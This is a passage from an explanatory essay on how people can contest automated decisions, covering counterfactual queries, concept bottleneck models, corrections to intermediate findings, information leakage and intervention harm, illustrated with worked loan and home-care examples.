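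This kind of evidence is probably the most useful of the three in practice, because a document can prove the error and the bank's own model can show that it mattered. To use it, the applicant must be able to see what is in her file and find out what the model would do with other values. Freiesleben and colleagues call the second part "what-if" access and would limit it to a few relevant inputs.

An applicant who argues that the data is wrong disputes the file but accepts the model. An argument from multiplicity assumes the file is correct and disputes the choice of model, because other equally accurate models might have decided differently. An applicant with a false record therefore learns little from counting how many of 20 models would have reached the same decision, since all 20 would have used that record. The bank should correct the file before comparing the models' decisions.

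The third kind, neglected overruling evidence, consists of facts the model has no feature for. Suppose a school's software for detecting machine-written essays flags a student's work. The flag may be reasonable given the text alone, but the student then produces handwritten notes, dated drafts and a version history that show her writing the essay over two weeks. The accusation no longer stands once this evidence is considered along with the text.

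Freiesleben and colleagues defend this with the principle of total evidence, a rule from the philosophy of science that beliefs should rest on all the evidence available. They add a theorem that ideal models make no more normatively wrong decisions on average when they have more features. If every mistake counts equally, this is only guaranteed when the decision threshold is 0.5. For example, suppose a bank lends only to applicants whose probability of repaying is above 0.8, and 100 applicants each have a probability of 0.85. The bank approves them all, and 15 default. New evidence then shows that 50 of them are certain to repay and the other 50 have a probability of 0.7. The bank now refuses the second group, 35 of whom would have repaid, so its mistakes rise from 15 to 35. The bank is still better off by its own standard, because a threshold of 0.8 implies that one default is as bad as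 refusing four applicants who would have repaid. More evidence therefore serves the decision maker's aims but can harm some of the people being judged.

The software has no input for handwritten notes, so nobody can compute how much they should change the result. The student has to explain why the notes matter, and a teacher has to judge. Sometimes the evidence needed to overturn a wrong decision doesn't exist. If every available fact suggests that a borrower will default, but he later wins the lottery and would have repaid, then refusing the loan was normatively wrong even though he couldn't have proved it at the time.

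Supplying this evidence would cost organisations money and might expose trade secrets. In response, Freiesleben and colleagues question whether a decision maker that cannot support a challenge should automate the decision. They also argue that EU data protection law already gives people some rights to such evidence.

### What people can learn by querying the model

Huang and Grote are somewhat more hopeful about counterfactual explanations, partly because they require only enough evidence to start a review. They also consider discrimination complaints, which can succeed even if the prediction was accurate. If a counterfactual shows that changing the applicant's race would change the decision, it reveals a fault in the applicant's own case, so the problem of errors in nearby cases does not arise.

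Other kinds of discrimination are harder to prove. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs because of personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have led to an interview. He would still have to prove that his illness lowered the result and that the illness did not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs that supported the second point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not.

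In Huang and Grote's second example, a model has learned a generally sound pattern that does not fit one person. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case comes with too much iron. The counterfactual helps him see that his diagnosis matters, provided he already knows how diet, iron and fatigue are connected. Freiesleben and colleagues would call the diagnosis overruling evidence.

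Counterfactuals are a poor way to find mistakes in the data. Aisha applies for a mortgage, and the bank refuses because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She would discover the error from a counterfactual only if it happened to include that ratio and a limit she already met. It is much simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

To improve the decision subject's chances, Huang and Grote propose that she choose the counterfactuals and query the model several times, so that the organisation can't select only harmless ones. Her queries have to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Many people wouldn't know what to ask, so the proposal includes case workers who know the field and have seen earlier disputes. This makes the process much more expensive than sending everyone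 an automatic explanation.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, sets out a similar right in more detail, with a limit of 50 queries. In his example, a hiring model scores a 58-year-old woman at 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The difference entitles her to an appeal, at which the employer must justify it, but does not automatically reverse the rejection.

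Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they got access to evidence, and in one of the 11 where they did not. Four cases failed even though the organisation had given a detailed explanation, because the challengers could not check it. These figures do not show that access causes success, since lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, strong cases are more likely to win access, and Stewart classified all the disputes alone. But the figures are consistent with the experience of the Houston teachers, who had scores but no way to test them.

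### Is a false intermediate step like a false fact?

Although nobody can check at the time of the decision whether an applicant will repay, people can often check a staged model's intermediate steps, such as a finding that she has no steady income. A false step therefore resembles an incorrect feature value, except that the model produced it rather than receiving it as input. This comparison is an inference from a theorem by Freiesleben and colleagues, which is about input data.

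Suppose a staged loan model gives an applicant 2 points for a steady income and takes away 2 for a missed payment in the past year and 1 for high debts. The bank approves anyone with at least 1 point. The model reads a translator's bank statements and finds high debts, no missed payments and no steady income. Her total is −1, so the bank refuses. She then shows that two clients pay her a fixed sum every month. This counts as a steady income, so her total rises to 2 − 1 = 1 and she qualifies. As with the court judgment in the wrong file, she has proved the error, and recalculating the model's total shows that the error changed the outcome.

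The argument holds only if, in *y* = *h*(*c*), the part that computes the output, *h*, gives the right decision when the steps, *c*, are true. That is a strong assumption about a learned model, since *h* may have adapted to the mistakes that the part computing *c* usually makes. Replacing a false step with a true one can then lead to a wrong decision.

A second applicant has the same wrongly assessed income and high debts, and he has also missed a payment. His total is −3. Correcting the income raises it to −1, but the refusal stands. He did miss the payment, but only because the bank's own payment system was down that day, so he has to argue that the finding is irrelevant to whether he will repay. This is a case of overruling evidence. The exposed steps don't prove his argument, but he can see from them that he needs to explain the missed payment. If the bank accepts his explanation and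 removes the deduction, his total rises to 1 and he gets the loan.

Some steps are harder to check than an income. The therapist who disputed the label "confrontation" could point to a coding manual, but no document or manual can settle a step such as "seems unreliable". Showing that a step is false is as good a reason to overturn a decision as showing that a fact is false only if both sides accept some way of establishing whether the step is true.

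Where they do, exposing the steps could also make predictive multiplicity more useful. Suppose 7 models would approve an applicant and 13 would refuse her. The 7 all detect a steady income, the 13 do not, and their other steps match. Her payslips can then resolve the disagreement by showing whether her income is steady. If all 20 models produce the same steps but weight them differently, no document about her will show which weighting is right.

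## How does a concept bottleneck model let a person correct a step?

The translator in the loan example could get her refusal reversed because the bank's model computed its total only from named findings. A concept bottleneck model has the same structure, but it learns from examples both how to detect the findings and how to combine them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which revived an older idea. Around 2009, computer-vision researchers had built systems that recognised faces and animals through named attributes, but end-to-end networks soon became more accurate.

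### One path from input to output

One of the paper's two test cases is grading arthritis of the knee. The input *x* is an x-ray, the output *y* is a severity grade, and the concepts *c* are ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A concept predictor, *g*, estimates the concepts from the image, and an output function, *f* (written *h* above), computes the grade from those estimates:

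predicted grade = *f*(*g*(*x*))

To build such a model, developers can take an ordinary image-recognition network and resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept. During training, they penalise the network whenever a unit's value differs from the label for its concept. They therefore need training examples labelled with the value of every concept as well as the correct output, although the trained model needs only the image.

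A radiologist who sees that a detected "bone spur" is only a flaw in the image can set that value to "absent". This changes only the value in the model. Koh and colleagues point out that a concept such as swelling may predict severe arthritis without causing it. In that case, correcting a wrong entry for swelling would improve the prediction, but reducing the swelling would not treat the arthritis. A successful correction therefore does not show which actions would help the patient.

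The correction works because the concepts are the only path to the output. Many networks predict concepts as a side task, which often makes them more accurate. They compute the concepts and the output separately from the same image:

*c* ← *x* → *y*

Deleting the bone spur from this network's list doesn't change the grade, because the network doesn't compute the grade from the list. Other networks compute the output from both the concepts and the image. Deleting the bone spur from their lists may change the grade, but signs of the spur may still reach the output directly from the image, so a person can't reliably remove that one finding. All of these networks could show the same list of concepts, so a user can't tell from the list alone whether the output depends on it.

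### An invented care assessment

Imagine an agency that decides who gets care at home. Its model reads an assessor's notes and estimates the probability that each of three concepts is true:

- *c*₁: the applicant needs help to get out of bed
- *c*₂: she needs help to wash
- *c*₃: she has fallen in the past six months

It combines them into a score:

score = −2.0 + 1.5*c*₁ + 1.0*c*₂ + 0.8*c*₃

A logistic function, 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score)), turns the score into a probability that she qualifies, and the agency approves her if that probability is above 0.5.

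For one applicant the model predicts 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7. Her score is −2.0 + 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.56 = −0.24, which gives a probability of 0.44, and the agency refuses her. The list shows her that the model gave only a 0.2 chance that she needs help getting out of bed. The assessor had written "up and dressed when I arrived", but her daughter had lifted her out of bed an hour earlier. The daughter confirms this and the agency sets *c*₁ to 1. The score rises to −2.0 + 1.5 + 0.9 + 0.56 = 0.96 and the probability to 0.72, so she now qualifies.

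The agency could also have told her in advance which evidence would not be enough by itself. Proving beyond doubt that she needs help to wash would raise *c*₂ from 0.9 to 1 but would raise the probability only to 0.47.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Whether *f* handles a corrected value sensibly depends partly on what developers trained it on. Write *L*(*a*, *b*) for a penalty that grows as a prediction *a* departs from the label *b*, and Σ for the sum over all training examples. For concepts, the penalty also adds up over the whole list. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes:

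- **Independent:** *g* minimises Σ *L*(*g*(*x*), *c*), and *f* separately minimises Σ *L*(*f*(*c*), *y*). The output function learns from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** *g* learns in the same way and then stays fixed, while *f* minimises Σ *L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*). The output function learns from predicted concepts, including the wrong ones.
- **Joint:** *g* and *f* together minimise Σ [*L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ*L*(*g*(*x*), *c*)].

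In the joint scheme, λ sets the weight of concept errors relative to output errors. Suppose a small shift in what the "bone spur" unit measures would reduce the output penalty by 0.05 but increase the concept penalty by 0.20. The shift lowers the total penalty when 0.20λ < 0.05, or λ < 0.25. With a small λ, a unit can therefore come to measure something other than the concept it is named after, because this helps to predict the grade. This is one way leakage arises. At λ = 0, the concept labels have no influence and the model is an ordinary end-to-end one. As λ becomes very large, joint training approaches the sequential scheme.

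### What corrections did for knees and birds

The knee data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study that followed people who had the disease or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations of single knees. Their models predicted severity on a scale from 0 to 3, with a typical error of just over 0.4 (measured as root mean square error, which weights large mistakes more heavily). Replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values cut this error to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues corrected the concepts in the same order for every knee, starting with those whose correction had helped most on a separate set of x-rays.

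The independent model had slightly higher error than the other two before any correction, but the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct. This is expected, because its output function was trained on true concepts, so corrected values resembled its training inputs, while the other two were trained on predicted concepts. In a joint model with λ at only 0.01, using true values slightly increased the error.

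In the second test, the models identified 200 bird species in photographs from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes as a group, so one correction set all the wing-colour attributes. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups, probably because they chose the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird shown. The independent model again benefited most.

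In the sequential and joint versions of the bird models, *f* used raw scores with no fixed range, so it was unclear which number should stand for "present". For "present", the researchers chose a value near the top of the scores seen in training, and for "absent", one near the bottom. When they rebuilt the joint model to use probabilities, corrections worked better, but the model misidentified 22.4% of birds before any correction, compared with 19.9% for the original. A decision maker that expects many challenges might accept the extra errors, because corrections work better and are much easier to explain when the value is 1 or 0.

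In these experiments, a program, rather than a radiologist or birdwatcher, made the corrections by inserting labels from the dataset. The experiments therefore show how correct labels affect the output, but they don't test whether people would supply correct labels. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic for this reason.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) simulated less reliable helpers. Their models sorted pictures of fictional robots into two types by body parts. Without corrections, the standard concept bottleneck model was right 84.5% of the time. The table shows its accuracy when a helper could correct the concepts the model was least certain about.

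| Source of corrections | Up to one concept per robot | All concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, right 80% of the time on every concept | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model, right about 80% of the time overall | 83.9% | 83.6% |

The simulated expert helped more by answering one question than by answering all of them, because each extra answer could replace a correct value with a wrong one. The language model was about as accurate as the expert, but its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that needed correcting most often. How useful a helper's corrections are therefore depends on whether the helper is right where the concept bottleneck model is wrong, which overall accuracy does not measure.

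### Which concept to correct first

Checking all 112 attributes of every photograph would take longer than identifying the bird. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared rules for choosing which concepts to correct first. On the bird data, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when starting with the attributes whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with concepts labelled by dermatologists, the best rule started with the concepts expected to change the output most, though its lead over random choice was smaller. The rule estimates how far the output would move if a concept turned out to be present or absent, and weights the two cases by their predicted probability.

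The rules can lead to different first checks for the care applicant. Her least certain concept is the fall, at 0.7, so a reviewer who follows the uncertainty rule checks that first. Confirming it raises her probability to exactly 0.50, which is still not enough. A reviewer who follows the expected-change rule would check *c*₁ first because it has the largest weight, and that is where the mistake is.

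The rule that corrects the concept with the largest actual error first did exceptionally well on every dataset. Shin and colleagues note that it is unavailable in practice because nobody knows the true values in advance. In a challenge, though, the decision subject often knows some of them. The applicant can go straight to *c*₁ because she knows that her daughter lifts her out of bed. The other rules are more useful to an operator with many cases and little time. If an organisation used them to limit which concepts people may dispute, it would prevent people from challenging mistakes the model made with high confidence.

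Shin and colleagues also found that independent training usually made corrections most effective. When they corrected every concept, the error fell to zero on the birds but stayed around 29% on SkinCon, probably because the skin concepts leave out things that matter for the diagnosis. In artificial data where the researchers hid half of the concepts needed for a right answer, 13% of predictions were still wrong after every available correction.

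The perfect result on birds is also partly due to how researchers prepared the labels. They gave all birds of one species the same attributes, by majority vote, so a full list of correct attributes comes close to naming the species. Most black terns in the data have black underparts, for example, so all of them are labeled that way, even those that are visibly white underneath. People who contest a decision are often exceptions of this kind, and a model trained on such labels learns to assign them the majority's attributes.

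### Where concepts and their labels come from

The bird labels needed a vote because they were unreliable. Each came from a single crowdworker who was not an expert on birds, and some called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown. The knee labels came from radiologists. Two readers judged the two joint-space concepts, but only one judged the other eight, and only in people who had shown definite arthritis in at least one knee at some point. For everybody else, Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis and entered those eight features as absent. In these data, "no bone spur" can therefore mean that nobody recorded whether there was one.

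A similar shortcut, entering 0 for any attribute that is not visible, can cause corrections to increase the model's error. Shin and colleagues tested this common practice on bird photographs for which the model had already predicted every attribute correctly, and the error rose to more than seven times its original level. A form for challenging a decision therefore needs a "cannot tell" option that the model does not treat as "no".

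Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the ten datasets that appeared most often in 123 papers on these models. They judged that eight contained subjective concepts and that at least six had errors or uncertainty in the labels. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports tests on datasets of birds and other animals in which corrections helped less as the training labels became noisier, whichever rule selected the concepts to correct. Noisier labels also lowered accuracy after every concept had been corrected, so accurate corrections during a challenge could not fully make up for bad training labels.

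Good labels are expensive, since a task with 50 concepts needs 50 judgements per example. Many developers now get them from vision-language models, which relate images to text. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three methods. The developer can measure how similar an image is to the concept's description, run a detector that looks for the described object, or ask a model a yes-or-no question about the image. Models can also choose the concepts. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet list the concepts for classifying news articles, then added together similarity scores for the pictures and the text. A person could hardly dispute a similarity score, because nobody can say what the right score would have been. A yes-or-no answer is easier to contest. Skirzyński and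 colleagues note that some recent systems, which have a language model answer fixed questions and then apply a rule to its answers, are also concept bottleneck models.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares machine labels with the existing annotations of three datasets. The first figure in each cell is precision, the share of assigned labels that were right, and the second is recall, the share of correct labels that the model found.

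| Labelling model | Computer-drawn shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (similarity) | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO (detection) | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 (questions) | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The labelling models did worst on the shapes, even though a child could name their colours and forms. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawings were too unlike the images these models had learned from. The labelling models are small by today's standards and newer ones may well do better, but developers can't assume that a concept is easy for a machine because it is easy for people. A good final result also doesn't prove that the concepts are sound, since some models predicted the output well from poor concepts.

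Expert labels for a small share of the images can correct much of the error that comes from relying on machine labels. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on skin-lesion images, with seven types of lesion as the concepts. The score was the chance that a model would rank an image that has a concept above one that lacks it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three models that relied on machine labels scored between 0.50 and 0.57. The paper's own model started with expert labels for 340 images, about 5% of the training set, and extended them to other images that a vision model identified as similar. It scored 0.88 or 0.92, depending on the vision model. A standard concept bottleneck model with expert labels for every image scored 0.91.

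More labelling cannot make up for a relevant concept missing from the list. In one of the robot tests, the annotators had listed the six foot shapes they had seen, but 40% of the robots in the test had one of four other shapes. With every listed concept corrected, the model was correct for 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet and 92% of the rest. When the list instead had a single concept for whether the feet were pointed or flat, the model was correct for 91% and 93%, respectively. A broader concept may therefore cover people the designers did not foresee, but it also leaves more room for argument about who falls under it.

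### A definition that two people can apply alike

The care applicant's first concept, "needs help to get out of bed", depends on what the assessor counts as help. Suppose that her daughter doesn't lift her but stands beside the bed in case she falls. One assessor counts this as help and sets *c*₁ to 1, which gives a probability of 0.72 and an approval. Another doesn't count it and sets *c*₁ to 0, which gives a score of −0.54 and a probability of 0.37, lower than before the applicant complained. The assessors agree about what happens in the bedroom, and the model applies the same weights for both, so the results differ only because the assessors interpret "help" differently.

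To settle this disagreement, the agency has to decide whether standing by counts as help, write that into the definition and have its labellers use it. More evidence from the daughter cannot settle it. If the labellers had counted only lifting, the weight of 1.5 reflects what lifting implies about a person's need for care, and a reviewer who later counts standing by is giving the model a different concept under the same name. The agency can look for unclear definitions before training by having two assessors label the same notes separately and comparing their answers. A concept on which they often disagree needs a clearer definition before anyone can show that the model got it wrong.

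## Can correcting a true error make the decision worse?

A correction can turn a right decision into a wrong one when the model has made two mistakes that cancel out. Suppose the care agency's model reads the notes on a second applicant, who needs help to get out of bed, can wash by herself and has fallen in the past six months. The true values of the three concepts are 1, 0 and 1, but the model predicts 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, so it underestimates her difficulty getting up and overestimates her difficulty washing.

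| Findings the agency corrects | Values in the model | Score | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.51 | Approve |
| Washing | 0.4, 0, 0.8 | −0.76 | 0.32 | Refuse |
| Getting up | 1, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.72 | Approve |
| Washing and getting up | 1, 0, 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.53 | Approve |
| All three | 1, 0, 1 | 0.30 | 0.57 | Approve |

She qualifies, and the model approves her despite three wrong findings. If a reviewer corrects only the finding about washing, which she can do by herself, the agency refuses her even though its file is now more accurate. The agency could correct the three findings in six orders, and the three that put washing before getting up all produce a refusal along the way.

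Correcting a true error can make the decision worse even when every concept matches its name exactly. In a trained model, leakage is a second cause, and it is harder to see.

### How a value comes to carry more than its name

Suppose that living alone also affects who qualifies for care, but the agency left it off the list of concepts. If developers train both parts of the model jointly, the model can learn to give people who need help to wash a value of 0.95 if they live alone and 0.75 if they do not. A reader would take both values to mean "probably needs help to wash", but the output function can learn to treat 0.95 as a stronger case. If a reviewer then confirms that someone with a value of 0.75 needs help to wash and changes the value to 1, the model treats her as if she lived alone.

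Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage with mutual information, *I*(*A*; *B*), which measures how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. Write *ĉ*ᵢ for the predicted value of a concept, *c*ᵢ for its true value and *y* for the correct output. The value leaks information about the output if

*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *y*) > *I*(*c*ᵢ; *y*)

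so that the prediction reveals more about the right decision than the truth about that concept would. A value can also leak information about other concepts on the list.

Leakage helps a model most when the list of concepts is incomplete, meaning that someone who knew every listed concept would still be unsure of the right output. Most real lists are incomplete, and because training rewards accurate outputs, it favours any way of passing on the missing facts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the usual training does nothing to prevent leakage, because it makes each value predict its concept without stopping the value from carrying other information.

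A LessWrong post, *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, reports that jointly trained bird-classification models put most of the extra information into concepts that rarely vary. If this holds more widely, a finding that is almost always "absent" deserves particular suspicion, because small changes in its score may affect the decision for reasons unrelated to its name.

Developers also let extra information through on purpose. In a hybrid model, a residual path computes unnamed numbers *z* from the same input, and the output is *f*(*ĉ*, *z*). This recovers accuracy that an incomplete list would lose, but nobody can interpret *z*, and correcting *ĉ* normally leaves *z* unchanged.

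### Why the model can misread a true value

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, give the most precise account of how corrections go wrong. Let *S* be the set of concepts that someone corrects, and let *R*(*S*) be the model's average loss, a penalty for wrong outputs, after those corrections and with *z* unchanged. Intervention harm is the increase in that loss:

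harm(*S*) = *R*(*S*) − *R*(no corrections)

A positive value means the corrections made the outputs worse on average. Verghese and colleagues call this "endpoint harm" if *S* contains every concept on the list and "partial harm" if some concepts remain uncorrected. Partial harm matters more in practice, because few people will check a whole list.

A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. For the second care applicant, correcting only the finding about washing raises this loss from 0.67 to 1.14, while correcting all three findings lowers it to 0.55. Intervention harm is an average over everyone, so a correction that Verghese and colleagues would call safe can still raise the loss for her.

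Espinosa Zarlenga proposed two conditions for "benign" leakage, the kind that should leave corrections working. The first, sufficiency, requires the residual path to keep all the information in the input that is relevant to the output and missing from the named concepts. The second is localisation, which means that the model's information about a named concept is in that concept's own value. Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that correcting a concept can still do unlimited harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely.

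The proof constructs a model that behaves this way. In a version adapted to the care agency, an applicant should get 1 hour of care a day if she needs help getting up, plus 3 hours if she lives alone. Only the first fact is a named concept. The residual path holds a flag that shows whether exactly one of the two facts is true, and the model infers whether she lives alone by comparing the flag with its prediction for the first fact.

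1. An applicant needs help to get up and lives alone, so she should get 4 hours.
2. The model wrongly predicts that she does not need help to get up. She does live alone, so the flag is set to "differ".
3. From "no help" and "differ", the model correctly infers that she lives alone. It awards 0 + 3 = 3 hours, which is one too few.
4. A reviewer corrects the concept to "needs help". The flag still reads "differ", so the model now infers that she does not live alone and awards 1 + 0 = 1 hour.

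The true correction increases the shortfall from one hour to three. If living alone were worth ten hours, the shortfall would grow from one hour to ten.

The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. Espinosa Zarlenga had also acknowledged that no property of the concept values alone can guarantee useful corrections, because the result depends on how the output function uses them. Verghese and colleagues suggest a more ordinary cause that needs no residual path. If someone corrects only one of two closely related concepts, the model may receive a combination that was absent from its training data, and its output may be unreliable.

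### Training a model to accept corrections

Verghese and colleagues tested two additions to the training objective. One, the endpoint loss that Espinosa Zarlenga had introduced, is the model's loss after every concept has been set to its true value. It rewards good outputs at that point, but doesn't measure the outputs when only some concepts have been corrected.

Their own addition, the monotonic loss, covers the steps in between. During training, a program picks a random set of concepts to correct and then one more. The penalty is

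max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it)

For the second care applicant, the penalty would be 0.47 if the finding on washing were corrected first, and zero if the finding on getting up were corrected first. The model could lower this penalty by distorting its findings, so the researchers let it change only the residual path and the output function.

They tried both losses on the bird photographs Koh and colleagues used. They drew up 80 lists of 50 attributes, trained three hybrid models on each list, and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. With the endpoint loss alone, 91.2% of these correction paths passed through at least one state with a higher average loss than the uncorrected model. Adding the monotonic loss reduced this to 51.4%.

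These percentages sound worse than they are because any increase above 0.00000001 counted as harmful. With the endpoint loss alone, the worst partial harm on the sampled paths averaged 0.0054, which is about the same as lowering the probability of the right species from 50% to 49.7%. With both losses, it averaged a negligible 0.0004.

The average benefit was also tiny. Without either loss, correcting all 50 attributes made the outputs slightly worse, with an endpoint harm of 0.0198. With the endpoint loss, the harm was −0.0019, meaning that correction improved the outputs, but only by the equivalent of raising a probability from 50% to 50.1%.

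The added losses hardly changed the models' accuracy in identifying species, which stayed at about 78%, but they made the findings less accurate. The mean squared error of the predicted concepts was 0.141 with neither loss, 0.156 with the endpoint loss and 0.146 with both. A decision maker that trains a model this way may therefore give people slightly more false findings to dispute.

Harm was more common where the concept list left more unexplained, both in the bird data and in artificial data with five named concepts and others withheld from the model. In the artificial data, 84% of paths were harmful when the researchers used neither loss.

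*When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) warns against reading low harm as evidence that corrections help. Its example is a radiologist who corrects the description of a lump's margin on a breast ultrasound before reading the malignancy score. If the model ignores the correction, the score does not change, so the harm is zero but the correction has not helped. In the robot tests by Skirzyński and colleagues, one type of model had this weakness. It replaced each corrected concept with a learned set of numbers for "present" or "absent". The two sets were nearly identical for any concept the model's detector could not recognise, so corrections had little effect for the concepts that most needed them.

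An overall gain in accuracy can also hide individual decisions that became wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test on bird photographs in which a program raised the values of all the attributes that were truly present. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. Per 1,000 photographs, about 143 wrong answers became right and 76 right answers became wrong. The program did not lower the values of attributes that were absent, so replacing all the values with the correct ones might give a different balance of gains and losses.

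### Should developers try to remove leakage?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues for controlling leakage instead of eliminating it, because a leak-free model with an incomplete list of attributes is often too inaccurate to use. The main evidence comes from the bird task with only 22 of its 112 attributes. Before any correction, a hybrid model with 500 unnamed values, trained with a heavily weighted endpoint loss, was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without a residual path. The hybrid model also benefited from corrections.

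The hybrid model also seemed to use the named concepts in much the same way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five values with the largest weights in each model, and the two lists shared 4.3 entries on average. Two models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5 entries. Without the endpoint loss, the hybrid model's overlap fell to 2.0.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of training. When their model had 500 residual values and was trained without the endpoint loss, its accuracy barely changed however many concepts they corrected. When they added the endpoint loss, corrections improved accuracy substantially. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that some leaky models stop responding to corrections, but attributes this to their training.

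This evidence is good, but it probably overstates how much corrections help. Both experiments used the majority-vote bird labels, which reveal much of the answer. Marcou and colleagues report that a simple classifier given only the 22 true attributes got 84.9% of the birds right. When Verghese and colleagues used labels for individual photographs, even a full set of corrections hardly helped, though the models also differed in other ways.

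The hybrid model's advantage of almost 26 percentage points comes largely from unnamed values. If one of those values causes a wrong decision, nobody can identify it. The comparison of weights also leaves out this problem, which matters most to someone contesting a decision.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list even a leak-free model gives only a partial explanation. Such a model does leave out part of the world, but it still fully explains the decision because it shows an applicant everything that affected the outcome. If living alone is not on the list, she knows that the model did not use it and can raise it as a missing fact. With a residual path, she cannot tell whether the model already used it.

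Other researchers instead try to remove leakage during training. Almudévar and colleagues propose a "minimal" bottleneck, in which each value keeps only the information about its own concept. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalise the information that concept values carry about the input while preserving what helps to predict the output. In their jointly trained bird models without the penalty, accuracy dipped partway through a series of corrections, a drop they attribute to leakage. With the penalty, accuracy rose each time they corrected another group of attributes.

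Galliamov and colleagues also measured how much extra information individual concept values carried, using a score on which lower is better. With the full list of bird attributes, the penalty reduced the score from 4.7 to 2.0 without reducing accuracy. When they removed the most informative half of the attributes, the score was 16.3 without the penalty and 13.2 with it. The model with the penalty therefore leaked far more with half the list missing than the model without it did with the full list. This supports Espinosa Zarlenga's point that incompleteness is the underlying problem, and suggests that adding the missing concepts would help more than penalising leakage.

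Marcou and colleagues try a third approach, which keeps the residual path but updates it after a correction. Their model learns how the named concepts and residual values vary together. If *m* and *r* are its original estimates for a concept and a residual value, and someone corrects the concept to *v*, the simplest case of the update is

new *r* = *r* + (covariance of the two / variance of the concept) × (*v* − *m*)

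The same rule updates other named concepts. This spares people from correcting related findings one by one, but it can work against someone who is an exception. People who can wash by themselves can usually also get out of bed without help. If a reviewer corrected the finding on washing to show that the second care applicant can wash by herself, such a model would probably lower its estimate that she needs help to get up, which is already too low.

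### Testing a model before promising that corrections count

Someone who contests one finding needs to know how correcting it would affect the decision in her own case if the other findings stay the same. She can work this out herself from the care agency's published weights. If a model has a residual path or a more complicated output function, the organisation would have to run the correction for her.

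People will mostly dispute findings that count against them, which can produce wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals. The first care applicant raised her probability from 0.44 to 0.72 by proving that she needs help to get up. If she could in fact wash by herself and had not fallen, correcting every finding would give only 0.38. The agency could recheck every finding whenever someone disputes one, which would also catch errors that cancel each other out. But this takes more work, and people may be reluctant to complain if they could lose on a point they never raised.

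Before promising that corrections will count, a decision maker should take past cases where it knows both the true findings and the right decision, and correct the model's findings one at a time and in small groups. It should count the decisions that change from wrong to right separately from those that change from right to wrong, because an average can hide the second group. Random corrections are a poor guide, and Verghese and colleagues list them as a limitation of their own work. The test should correct the findings that people are likely to dispute and include unusual applicants.

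Putting in false values is a second way to check whether a model's decisions depend on its concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compares two kinds of model on the bird data and finds that the one that gained more accuracy from true concepts also lost more from false ones. Greater dependence on the concepts would explain this, though the paper notes that the model's larger capacity might too. If neither true nor false values change many decisions, there is little point in inviting people to correct them.

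If a model fails these tests, the organisation can still let people dispute the model's findings. But a person should then decide the case from scratch, instead of entering the correction and accepting the model's new output.

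## How can a decision be laid out as arguments that a person can attack?

A concept bottleneck model has a fixed list of findings. The care applicant can correct the value for "needs help to get out of bed", but she can't add a reason that the developers left off the list. In an argument graph, the intermediate steps are reasons for and against a decision, and a person can weaken one, remove it or add a reply to it.

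### Why displaying reasons is not enough

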